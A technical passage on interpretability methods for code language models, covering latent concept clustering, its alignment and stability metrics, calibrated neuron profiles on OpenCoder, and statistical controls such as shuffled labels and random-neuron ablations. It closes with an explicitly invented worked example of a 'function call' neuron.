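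Hierarchical clustering compares every pair of vectors, which takes about 400 GB of memory for 200,000 words. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, showed that k-means can cluster 906,000 words with less than 14 GB. In a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech, k-means clusters also matched those labels more often than hierarchical clusters of the same words did (60.2% against 47.8%).

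Sharma and colleagues brought the method to code under the name Code Concept Analysis. It has six steps:

1. Split the programs into grammar tokens with the Tree-sitter parser and run them through a code model.
2. Take one vector for each grammar token at each layer.
3. Remove tokens that occur more than 15,000 times, which leaves about 310,000 tokens.
4. Sort the vectors of each layer into 350 clusters with k-means, and discard any cluster with more than 15,000 tokens.
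5. Compare each cluster with the syntax labels from the parser.
6. Show a language model the cluster's tokens and the lines they come from, and ask it for a name and a description.

The paper's main text gives the number of programs as 30,000, but its appendix on computing resources gives about 4,000.

Without the lines of code in step 6, GPT-4o called a cluster of `<` symbols "Opening Bracket" when the symbols were constraining a type. After the researchers improved the prompt, one expert judged 95.8% of the labels acceptable and preferred the model's semantic tags to human ones for 83.2% of clusters. But a language model can probably find a plausible name for many lists of tokens, and the researchers didn't test GPT-4o on randomly drawn lists.

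In step 2, a grammar token such as `cart_items` can span several model tokens, so the researchers had to reduce several vectors to one. For English words, Dalvi and colleagues took the mean. Sharma and colleagues don't say what they did for code, and this affects how we should interpret some of their clusters. One contains variable names that end in "1", such as `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1`. If each name's vector came from its last model token, and that token was `1`, the cluster may reflect the digit more than the rest of the name. Taking the mean would have reduced the digit's influence without removing it.

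Tokenization also affects how English words cluster. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) found that up to 48% of a model's clusters matched a shared sequence of letters. These matches were most common in multilingual models, which split words into more pieces.

### Alignment and coverage

To compare clusters with syntax labels, Sharma and colleagues use two measures that Hawasly and colleagues had introduced to compare clustering algorithms. A cluster C aligns with a category H if

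|C ∩ H| / |C| ≥ θ

where θ is a threshold such as 90%. Alignment is the share of clusters that align with some category. Coverage is the share of categories that have at least one aligned cluster. The overall score is the average of the two.

Suppose k-means has sorted 40 tokens into four clusters of ten, and there are three categories:

| Cluster | Identifiers | Numbers | Strings | Aligned at 90%? |
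|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | yes, identifiers |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | yes, identifiers |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 0 | yes, identifiers |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | no |

Alignment is 3/4, or 75%. Coverage is only 1/3, because no cluster aligns with numbers or strings. The overall score is 0.54.

Coverage is a more lenient measure than it sounds, because a single pure cluster of 20 strings would cover the category "string" even if thousands of other strings were scattered over the remaining clusters.

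For the last layer of CodeBERT, 328 of the 350 clusters (94%) aligned with a category at the 90% threshold, but they covered only 36 categories, half of the total. Covering 36 categories could take as few as 36 clusters, so the other 292 could all contain identifiers. Step 3 may explain some of the missing categories, since a category can't have a cluster if its tokens were removed from the data. When Hawasly and colleagues removed rare and frequent words from the data for Llama 2, coverage of parts of speech fell from 55.6% to 28.9%.

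### How much alignment would chance produce?

If most tokens are identifiers, a cluster can align with "identifier" by luck. The table shows the probability that at least 90% of the tokens in a randomly filled cluster are identifiers:

| Identifiers among all tokens | Cluster of 10 | Cluster of 100 | Cluster of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 74% | 58% | 53% |
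| 95% | 91% | 99% | almost 100% |

The 350 clusters contain 310,000 tokens, an average of about 900 each. At that size, chance could explain most of the 328 aligned clusters only if a single category made up more than 90% of the tokens. The paper doesn't report the sizes of the categories or a chance baseline, such as the alignment after shuffling tokens between clusters.

Its results for other models provide a rough substitute. Shuffled clusters would give about the same alignment for every model tested on the same tokens, but the actual figures differ widely:

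| Model, before fine-tuning | Clusters aligned at 90% | Categories covered | Clusters with a shared prefix | Clusters with a shared suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 94% | 50% | 33% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 78% | 28% | 26% | 21% |
| UniXcoder | 27% | 7% | 11% | 9% |

The simplest explanation based on chance is probably wrong for CodeBERT. If random clusters aligned 94% of the time, UniXcoder's 27% alignment rate would be very hard to explain. Random clusters of this size would also be unlikely to align with 36 different categories.

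Repeated words are a more serious concern. A cluster may consist of one word that occurs hundreds of times, and Sharma and colleagues' labelling prompt includes an example cluster that contains only the symbol `.`. Every dot is likely to have the same syntax label, so this cluster would align perfectly even if the vectors encoded only the token's identity. To guard against this in the English studies, Dalvi and colleagues removed words that occurred more than ten times, and Hawasly and colleagues counted only clusters with more than five different words. In the code study, one word can occur up to 15,000 times, enough to fill about 17 clusters of average size.

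Two other results fit this explanation. Models in the table with more syntactic alignment also have more clusters with shared spelling, though three models are too few to establish a pattern. CodeBERT's syntactic alignment is highest in the early and middle layers, where a vector is likely to depend most on the token itself. For English, Sajjad and colleagues found that grammatical categories aligned best in later layers. An English word's part of speech often depends on its context, while `public` is an access modifier wherever it occurs in Java.

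An earlier experiment shows that a probe can classify most code tokens from their identity alone. *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models* (Sharma, Hu et al., 2023) trained a linear probe to predict the syntactic class of Java tokens from CodeBERT's activations, with 99% accuracy. The paper then gave each distinct token a random class and retrained the probe, which still reached 77% because it could memorise each token's class. Once tokens whose class never varies, such as `=` and `)`, were removed, the probe scored 86% on the real classes and 15% on the random ones.

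The same control would work for clusters. An analyst could assign each distinct word a random category, keep that assignment fixed, and compute alignment again. Clusters that contain only one distinct word would still align, so only alignment above the level obtained with random categories would show that the model groups different words by category.

Fine-tuning gives better evidence that the clusters reflect something in the model. After Sharma and colleagues trained CodeBERT to label syntax-tree nodes, aligned clusters rose only from 328 to 341, but the categories they covered rose from 36 to 55. For UniXcoder, aligned clusters rose from 96 to 343 and covered categories from 5 to 48. This shows that clusters can change with what a model has learned, although here the training task supplied the categories.

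### Are the clusters stable when the code changes?

Sharma and colleagues also edited the programs in ways meant to preserve their behaviour, clustered the new vectors, and compared the two sets of clusters. They matched each old cluster Cᵢ with one new cluster C′ᵢ so that the total overlap was as large as possible, and computed the Cluster Sensitivity Index (CSI):

CSI = 1 − (1/K) Σᵢ |Cᵢ ∩ C′ᵢ| / |Cᵢ ∪ C′ᵢ|

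Here K is the number of clusters. A CSI of 0 means that the clusters are identical, and 1 means that no matched pair shares a token. If two clusters of ten tokens share eight, their union has 12 tokens and the CSI is 0.33. If they share seven, it is 0.46. These are some of the results:

| Edit | CSI |
|---|---|
| Negate Boolean expressions | 0.232 |
| Rename identifiers | 0.325 |
| Change the capitalisation of identifiers | 0.328 |
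| Insert statements that do nothing | 0.416 |
| Insert instrumentation code | 0.440 |
| Randomise the order of statements | 0.469 |

Renaming therefore changes the clusters about as much as replacing two tokens in ten, and reordering changes them about as much as replacing three in ten. Inserted code may raise the index simply because new tokens enlarge the union, even when all the old ones stay together. Randomising the order of statements can also change what a program does, in which case we might expect its vectors to change too.

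The paper reports an average CSI of 0.288 and concludes that the clusters are robust. That average includes three fine-tuned models, which aren't edits to the code. The 11 edits alone average 0.312. Two of the fine-tuned models have a CSI of exactly zero, which would mean that fine-tuning left every cluster unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the results for one of them, the model trained to detect compilation errors, whose aligned clusters fell from 328 to 306.

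It's also unclear what CSI to expect if the code didn't change at all. K-means starts from random positions and can reach a different solution each time, so two runs on the same vectors would usually have a CSI above zero. Renaming would account for most of the 0.325 if that baseline were 0.05, but almost none of it if the baseline were 0.3.

### Do clusters help people understand a prediction?

The clusters' main practical use is to explain individual predictions. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) introduced the approach for English, where one word, such as "trump", can belong to several clusters depending on its context. Sharma and colleagues applied it to a CodeBERT model fine-tuned to recognise programming languages. Integrated Gradients, an attribution method, first scores how much each token contributed to the prediction. A classifier then assigns the highest-scoring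 tokens to clusters, and a language model explains how each cluster relates to the prediction.

Three researchers with experience in programming languages evaluated the explanations. For each program, they saw the most important token, the predicted language, a word cloud of the token's cluster and the language model's explanation. The first question was whether the token did "by itself indicate which language the code belongs to". The second was "Does having additional concept cluster information help with the prediction?"

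The answer to the first question was yes in 24.3% of cases, and to the second in 48.6%. The paper's headline figure is 37.0%, for cases where the token wasn't enough but the cluster helped. In the main text, this is a share of all cases, so token and cluster together explain 61.3%. The appendix could also mean that the cluster helped in 37.0% of the cases where the token wasn't enough, which would be only 28% of all cases.

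The annotators agreed moderately. Fleiss' κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.577 for the first question and 0.525 for the second. If the percentages above are averages over the annotators, two annotators gave the same answer about 84% of the time on the first question and 76% on the second, compared with 63% and 50% by chance.

Annotators could easily answer yes to the second question, because it follows an explanation written to connect the cluster to the language. The language model's prompt had also named the correct language. Showing some annotators a random cluster with an equally confident explanation would have made the comparison fairer. The study also measures whether clusters help people, not whether CodeBERT used the information in them.

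### What clusters and phrases each leave out

The symbol `<` illustrates what clusters add. It can compare two numbers, open a list of types as in `List<String>`, or begin a block of PHP code as in `<?`. A parser can tell these roles apart, and clusters can help show whether the model does too. If the vectors for `<` in comparisons cluster with those for `>`, `==` and `!=`, while the vectors for `<` in PHP tags fall into another cluster, the model must represent the two uses differently. Looking at one phrase at a time wouldn't reveal this, because the evidence comes from comparing the same symbol across many programs.

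CodeBERT computes the vector at `<` from the code on both sides. In a left-to-right model, that vector can reflect only `<` and the code before it, so the same analysis might find fewer distinctions between these roles at `<` and more at the next token.

Clusters of token activations discard order and adjacency. A cluster of opening parentheses doesn't show which call each one belongs to or where that call ends. A loop spans several tokens, so it can't be a member of a cluster, and its tokens will usually be spread over many clusters.

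Hawasly and colleagues made a first attempt to combine the two approaches. In a BERT model fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, they looked for runs of two to five words within the clusters and found many more with k-means than with hierarchical clustering. They call these results preliminary, and neighbouring words may have similar vectors just because they share a context. For code, one could pool the vectors over each call or statement and cluster the results, but this would require all the pooling decisions that token clusters seem to avoid.

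### Vector-quantised concepts

Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, propose an alternative to k-means that needs less memory. It learns a "codebook" of a few hundred vectors, each of which stands for one concept. A small encoder turns a token's activation vector h into a vector z, the method picks the codebook vector e closest to z, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from e alone. The encoder and decoder learn by minimising

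‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.25 ‖z − e‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The second term keeps z close to its codebook vector. The codebook vectors themselves follow a moving average of the vectors assigned to them. K-means also assigns each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, but it does so in the model's original space, whereas this method first learns a space in which the assignment loses as little information as possible.

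The method trains on small batches, so its memory use hardly grows with the amount of data. With 500,000 tokens, it took about nine minutes and 2.5 GB, compared with seven minutes and 17.5 GB for k-means. Hierarchical clustering needed 229 GB for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger sets. K-means is therefore still practical for a dataset the size of Sharma and colleagues', and the memory saving would matter mainly for much larger collections of code.

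Yu and colleagues also tested whether the concepts matter for a model's predictions, which the code study did not. They took the vector from which the model makes its decision, removed the part that lies along its concept's direction v,

h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v

and measured how much the model's confidence changed. In nine main comparisons, the new method produced the largest change six times. Its advantage was clearest for the two left-to-right models. On toxic comments, for example, removing the concept changed Llama 2's confidence by 0.123, against 0.050 for k-means and 0.080 for hierarchical clustering. For RoBERTa, an encoder, the three methods were almost equal.

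They also report larger changes than for sparse autoencoder features in a Qwen model, such as 0.296 against 0.058 on film reviews. This comparison favours the codebook because they trained it on the same task's data but used a ready-made autoencoder. They also kept only the autoencoder's strongest feature at each token, although an autoencoder normally describes a token by many features at once.

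All of these tests use English film reviews, comments and news, so they don't show whether a codebook would find better categories of code than k-means. Like k-means, a codebook would also be limited to one concept per token. In `total += item.price`, the token `item` is an identifier, a loop variable and the start of an attribute access. An autoencoder can have a separate feature for each of these. The one-concept limit may be why some clusters fit no single label. Across the seven models Sajjad and colleagues tested, 28–56% of the clusters matched none of their individual categories, but combinations of up to three categories could explain most of these.

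## How can a phrase-level finding be tested?

A neuron can seem to respond to a phrase because of chance, the phrase's length, one token inside it, or the programs the analyst chose. The most detailed checks for code come from Wilam's study of OpenCoder-1.5B. They apply to single-token activations, but most can be adapted to activations pooled over a phrase.

### Calibrated concept profiles

A neuron's activation at a `for` loop also depends on the variable names, the nesting and the code nearby. Wilam therefore generates prompts from a written list of such factors, and draws each one at the rate at which it occurs in 253,398 public Python files. Each construct has two sets of prompts, and all constructs share a third:

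- Set A contains the construct in its normal role, such as a `for` loop.
- Set B contains the same token outside that role, as in the earlier keyword controls.
- Set C is ordinary code, generated without any particular construct in mind.

Sets A and B have 720 prompts each. In every prompt, Wilam takes the activation x of each neuron at the construct's first token and converts it to

z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀

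where μ₀ and σ₀ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on set C. The neuron's score is its mean z over set A minus its mean z over set B. A score of 2 means that the neuron responds to the role by two of its ordinary standard deviations more than to the token alone. The scores of all 147,456 neurons form the construct's calibrated concept profile, and the 5% of neurons with the highest scores are its "carriers".

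Wilam measures the baseline values μ₀ and σ₀ separately for 20 kinds of position, which combine four classes of token with five parts of the prompt. Suppose a neuron's standard deviation is 0.5 at keywords and 2 at identifiers. A difference of 1 in its activation then counts as 2 standard deviations at a keyword but only 0.5 at an identifier. Which neurons count as carriers depends partly on the baseline. With coarser baselines, the new carrier sets shared a median of 73–87% of their members with the original ones. For 78 to 167 of the 169 constructs, depending on the baseline, this overlap was smaller than the agreement between two separate draws of prompts.

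### Measuring a difference in noise units

Wilam draws the prompts for sets A and B twice, with new names and surroundings the second time, and measures how far apart the resulting profiles are:

d = √(2(1 − cos))

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two profiles, and d is the distance between them after both are scaled to length 1. If two draws for the same construct have a cosine of 0.98, then d = √0.04 = 0.2, and this distance is the noise unit. If the profiles of two different constructs have a cosine of 0.82, then d = √0.36 = 0.6, or three noise units.

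Three noise units are weaker evidence than three standard errors, because both draws use the same eight basic code shapes for each construct and the unit therefore leaves out the variation between shapes. Wilam calculates confidence intervals by resampling the shapes to account for this. A construct's profile also depends on the mix of prompts. Changing the proportions of the logged factors moved the profile by a median of 2.34 noise units, almost as much as the difference between the two constructs in the example.

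### The nine checks on OpenCoder

Only the two null tests have a pass mark. The other seven checks set limits on how to use the profile.

| Check | Question | Outcome on OpenCoder-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Two draws | Do they give the same profile? | Median cosine of 0.986 |
| Number of prompts | How many does a stable profile need? | Median of 56 for a cosine of 0.99 with the full set |
| Prompt length | Does adding code change the scores? | 2.4% of neurons affected in the median construct, but 49% for `for` and 55% for `with` |
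| Mix of factors | Do other proportions change the profile? | Yes, by a median of 2.34 noise units |
| Intervals | Are they wide enough? | Yes at the median, but too narrow for 33 constructs |
| Nearby constructs | Do sets A and B contain the same ones? | No, for all eight compound statements checked |
| Shuffled labels | Is there still a profile after mixing A and B? | Passed, with real profiles a median of 10.7 times the null's 95th percentile |
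| Split halves | Do two halves of the same set give a profile? | Passed, with real profiles a median of 12.8 times the null's 95th percentile |
| Minimum σ₀ | Does the lower limit on σ₀ matter? | Hardly, at most 0.035 noise units |

Four checks, including both nulls, ran on only 31 constructs because they need activations from individual prompts.

Part of the sensitivity to length comes from the baselines. Code added before a loop can move the `for` into a later part of the prompt, where Wilam uses a different μ₀ and σ₀. With `for`, the share of affected neurons fell from 49% to 31% when the baseline stayed the same.

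The mismatch in nearby constructs is more serious, because a profile for `for` may partly reflect the constructs that tend to surround loops. Correcting for this mismatch moved the `for` profile by 2.95 noise units and the `with` profile by 5.50. Some of this movement may be noise, since the correction used only a fifth to a third of the prompts.

The method can study only constructs that pass a separate requirement, the read-site gate. At least 80% of the prompts in each set must have the same token at the position where Wilam takes the activation. Of 188 constructs, 169 passed, including all 143 built-in names. Most of the 19 failures involve symbols, which the tokenizer merges with their neighbours. The method can study calls to `len` but not function calls in general, where the most common token covered as few as 25% of the prompts. Function and class definitions also failed.

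### What the first token can show

Because the model has read only as far as `for`, the profile can't show whether a neuron responds to the complete loop or stays active inside it.

The text before the token also differs between the two sets. In set A, `for` begins a statement, whereas in set B it often follows a quotation mark, a `#` or other words in a string. Some carriers may therefore respond to the beginning of any statement. Comparing the profile with that of `while`, which also begins a statement, would help test this.

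The carriers depend on both the token and its role. When `for` introduced a loop in one set of prompts and a comprehension in the other, the two sets of carriers shared only about a quarter of their members. The two vocabulary entries for `for`, with and without an indent, shared 49% of their carriers when both introduced loops. Random sets would share 5%, and two draws for the same construct share 87%.

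### A procedure for pooled phrases

The following procedure combines tests from several fields, and many of these tests were developed for English. Each test can rule out one false explanation but leaves at least one other. No published study seems to have applied a comparable set of checks to activations pooled over phrases of code.

| Test | False explanation it removes | False explanation it leaves |
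|---|---|---|
| Compare with the best single token | The neuron responds to one token that every such phrase contains | It is active over a longer stretch that happens to include the phrase |
| Compare with random and boundary-crossing phrases of equal length | Any phrase this long, or any stretch nearby, would score as highly | It responds to punctuation that other constructs also use |
| Shuffle the labels and repeat the analysis | It stood out by chance among many neurons | It responds to something else that differs between the groups |
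| Test on unseen programs | The description fits only the programs used to find the neuron | Old and new programs share a style or template |
| Rename or retokenise the code | It depends on certain names or vocabulary entries | It responds to another cue that survives the edit |
| Remove it and compare with an equal number of random neurons | Removing any neurons would do the same damage | It has a general role in predicting code |

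### Single tokens and false boundaries

The single-token comparison can use the variance-explained score from earlier, calculated over individual tokens. The label "call" has to score higher than the best label that marks just one token in each call.

A test of whether pooling improves a classifier should let the competing method pool too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features with classifiers trained on ordinary activations, mostly on English datasets. With features from the last token, the autoencoder classifiers did better on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over the whole text raised this to 19.6%. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary classifiers could also pool, using learned weights, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from comparing a pooled method with an unpooled one.

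The classifier should also be trained on the positions where the analyst uses it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that maximum pooling did worse than using the last token for some English concepts, but the direction had been fitted only at the last token. The result therefore doesn't show that a direction fitted to all the tokens would do worse.

Vectors from single positions are a strong baseline, particularly for syntax. *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations* (2020) found that combining the vectors at a phrase's two ends detected English syntactic phrases better than pooling over the whole phrase, although maximum pooling came close.

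The boundary test compares each real phrase with other spans of the same length, because pooled scores often change with length. *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency* (2023) found that its own score tended to favour longer spans in English, whether or not they were real phrases.

The hardest competitors cross the phrase's boundaries, so that they contain part of the phrase and some of the code next to it. We can make them by shifting a phrase of n tokens left or right by 1 to n − 1 positions, which gives up to 2(n − 1) competitors. If the scores were independent random numbers, the real phrase would have the highest one with probability

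1 / (2n − 1)

The success rate expected by chance is 33% for two-token phrases and 11% for five-token ones. *Unsupervised Parsing by Searching for Frequent Word Sequences* (2024) reports a similar pattern in natural language, where random scores picked out about 40% of short phrases but 10% of long ones. A success rate of 30% would therefore be no better than chance for two-token phrases but well above chance for five-token ones.

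Scores for overlapping phrases aren't independent, because neurons are often active for several tokens in a row. Neuroscientists face the same problem with recordings over time. The *CANNs* (2026) toolkit shifts each recorded neuron's activity by a random amount and wraps the end around to the beginning. This preserves runs of activity but breaks their alignment with other neurons. We could shift activations along a source file in the same way, then pool them again over the original phrases.

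### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffled labels have a close relative in the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of English words from a model's activations. To measure how much a probe simply memorises, they also gave every distinct word a fixed random label, as the study of CodeBERT's Java tokens later did. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

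| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network was nearly as accurate when trained on meaningless labels. Its accuracy on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about the model's activations than the other probe's accuracy.

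Control tasks have limits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the two tasks differ in more than whether their labels are linguistically meaningful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and a difference in selectivity between two layers could mean only that words are easier to recognise in one of them.

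These ideas lead to two controls for phrases of code. Giving each function name a fixed random label tests whether a probe can memorise names. Shuffling the label "call" among phrases tests whether the result could arise by chance. The shuffling should preserve the label's relationship to any irrelevant feature that could predict it. If calls tend to occur late in a line, for example, we can shuffle labels only among phrases at similar positions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with positions in a model's reasoning.

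The analyst also has to repeat the search for the best neuron after each shuffle. Suppose we pool activations over 400 phrases and correlate each neuron's values with a random label. Each correlation will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Among 147,456 independent neurons, the highest will typically be about 4.4 standard deviations above zero, or 0.22. A correlation of 0.2 could therefore be convincing for a neuron chosen in advance, but not for one selected by this search, which would typically find a higher correlation by chance.

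We could instead correct the p-value of each neuron. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, multiplies a combined p-value by twice the number of neurons times the number of concepts. For OpenCoder's neurons and 169 constructs, the uncorrected p-value would have to be below about one in a billion to reach the usual 0.05 level. The smallest possible p-value with S shuffles is 1/(S + 1), so an ordinary shuffle test would need about a billion shuffles. Comparing the best real result with the best result from each shuffle avoids this problem, because each shuffle repeats the whole search. With 999 shuffles, the p-value can be as low as 0.001.

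An untrained model is a useful extra baseline, because a probe can pass this test even when the model has learned nothing. In Wilam's study, a linear probe on the neurons of an untrained copy of OpenCoder told set A from set B with a median accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for shuffled labels. This is possible because the activations of a network with random weights still carry information about the input.

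### New programs, names and tokens

A description should be tested on different programs from those used to write it, as Oikarinen and colleagues recommend. A random split may not be enough if the programs come from the same template. In *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, Kodner and Gupta (2020) reproduced positive results from a template-based test of English syntax with two models that had no access to syntax. One predicted each word from the few words before it, and the other had learned from scrambled input. For code, holding out whole repositories or templates is safer.

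The choice of score matters here as well. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 at the 20 tokens of a sample that belong to calls and 0 at the other 980. A description that covers only half of these 20 tokens still gives a difference in mean activation of 0.99, compared with 1 for the correct description. The correlation falls from 1 to 0.70, so it is much better at revealing that the description is too narrow. (The calibrated concept profile is also based on a difference in means, so a high score doesn't show whether a neuron responds to every loop or strongly to some of them.)

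Renaming and retokenising test whether a result depends on the surface form of the code. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes a feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When the text was translated into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature wasn't active on the French phrase. The feature's automatic description was "mentions of living rooms", but it responded to the English words.

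The equivalent for code is to rename functions and variables, or to change the spacing as TokDrift does. The analyst also needs a baseline for how much the result changes without a meaningful edit, which the study of cluster stability lacked. Wilam's two draws provide one for single tokens. The draws differ in names and surroundings, but their profiles have a median cosine of 0.986.

### Removing the neurons

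Random neurons are essential for interpreting an ablation, as the published tests on Qwen's construct-only neurons showed for `break`. Two results from natural language show how much the comparison can matter:

| Study | Effect of removing the selected neurons | Effect of removing random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) | The next word's part of speech changed in 41.2% of cases | 3.6% |
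| *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) | Performance on grammar tests fell by 7.88% | 5.82% |

Without the last column, both studies would seem to have found important neurons. In the second study, replacing the activations of random neurons with an average value did about three quarters as much damage as replacing those of the selected neurons.

Matching the number of neurons may still not make the comparison fair, because selected neurons are often more active, and replacing their values can change the model's activations more. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) also matches the layer and the size of the change relative to each neuron's normal variation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the matched random changes did about 1% as much damage as the changes to neurons selected for particular human languages.

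On OpenCoder, Wilam set each construct's carriers to zero and measured the model's loss at tokens that the grammar requires, such as the colon at the end of a loop header. This was possible for 16 constructs. At the end of training, zeroing the carriers raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing random sets of the same size. An increase of 0.40 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 0.67. The required tokens come after the one used to identify the carriers, so this evidence is not limited to the first token.

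The evidence is less consistent for individual constructs. The carriers did more damage than any of 320 random sets for only eight of the 16 constructs. A few random sets did far more damage than the rest, probably because they contained neurons that the model relies on heavily. Comparing the carriers with only one or two random sets could therefore be misleading.

The carrier neurons can also change as training continues. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, found that 14% of the carriers identified at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at about 2 trillion, the end of OpenCoder's main training run. Removing the original set at that point had an effect that Wilam couldn't distinguish from the effect of removing random neurons. A successful ablation therefore applies to one checkpoint, and the analyst has to repeat the search after further training.

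### An invented "function call" neuron

Suppose a search for neurons that respond to function calls produces two candidates, X and Y. Here are their activations on `names = sorted(cart_items)`:

| Neuron | `names` | `␣=` | `␣sorted` | `(` | `cart` | `_items` | `)` | line break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The call spans the five tokens from `␣sorted` to `)`, and both neurons have a mean activation of 1.8 over those tokens. The first two rows of the next table follow from these activations. The other rows are invented results for a larger set of programs.

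| Test | Neuron X | Neuron Y |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by "call" and by the best single token in it | 88% and 13% | 9% and 100% |
| Mean over the call and over the best boundary-crossing phrase | 1.8 and 1.6 | 1.8 and 1.8 |
| Correlation with "call", and the highest from 999 shuffled searches | 0.62 and 0.29 | 0.60 and 0.29 |
| Correlation on unseen repositories | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Mean over the call after renaming the function | 1.7 | 1.8 |
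| Mean over the call after changing `sorted(` to `sorted (` | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Rise in loss at `)` after removal | 0.030 nats | 0.001 nats |
| Random neurons that did at least as much damage | 4 of 999 | 380 of 999 |

Neuron Y fails as a call neuron. Its activity comes entirely from the opening parenthesis, and any five-token stretch that contains the parenthesis has the same mean. Adding a space before the parenthesis changes the token to `␣(`, and the neuron almost stops responding. But Y passes the shuffled-label test and the test on unseen repositories as easily as X does, so someone who pooled first and ran only those two tests would have accepted it as a call neuron.

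Neuron X passes all six tests. Its activity fits the call better than any single token or shifted phrase, and it persists when names and spacing change. The p-value for the ablation is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005. A much smaller rise in loss at other closing symbols, such as `]`, would suggest that X's role is specific to parentheses.

The tests don't settle exactly what X responds to. At `␣sorted`, before the model reaches the parenthesis, X may respond to function names. From the parenthesis onwards, it could be active inside any parentheses. If X also had a mean of about 1.8 over expressions such as `(price + tax)`, "inside parentheses" would describe it better than "function call".
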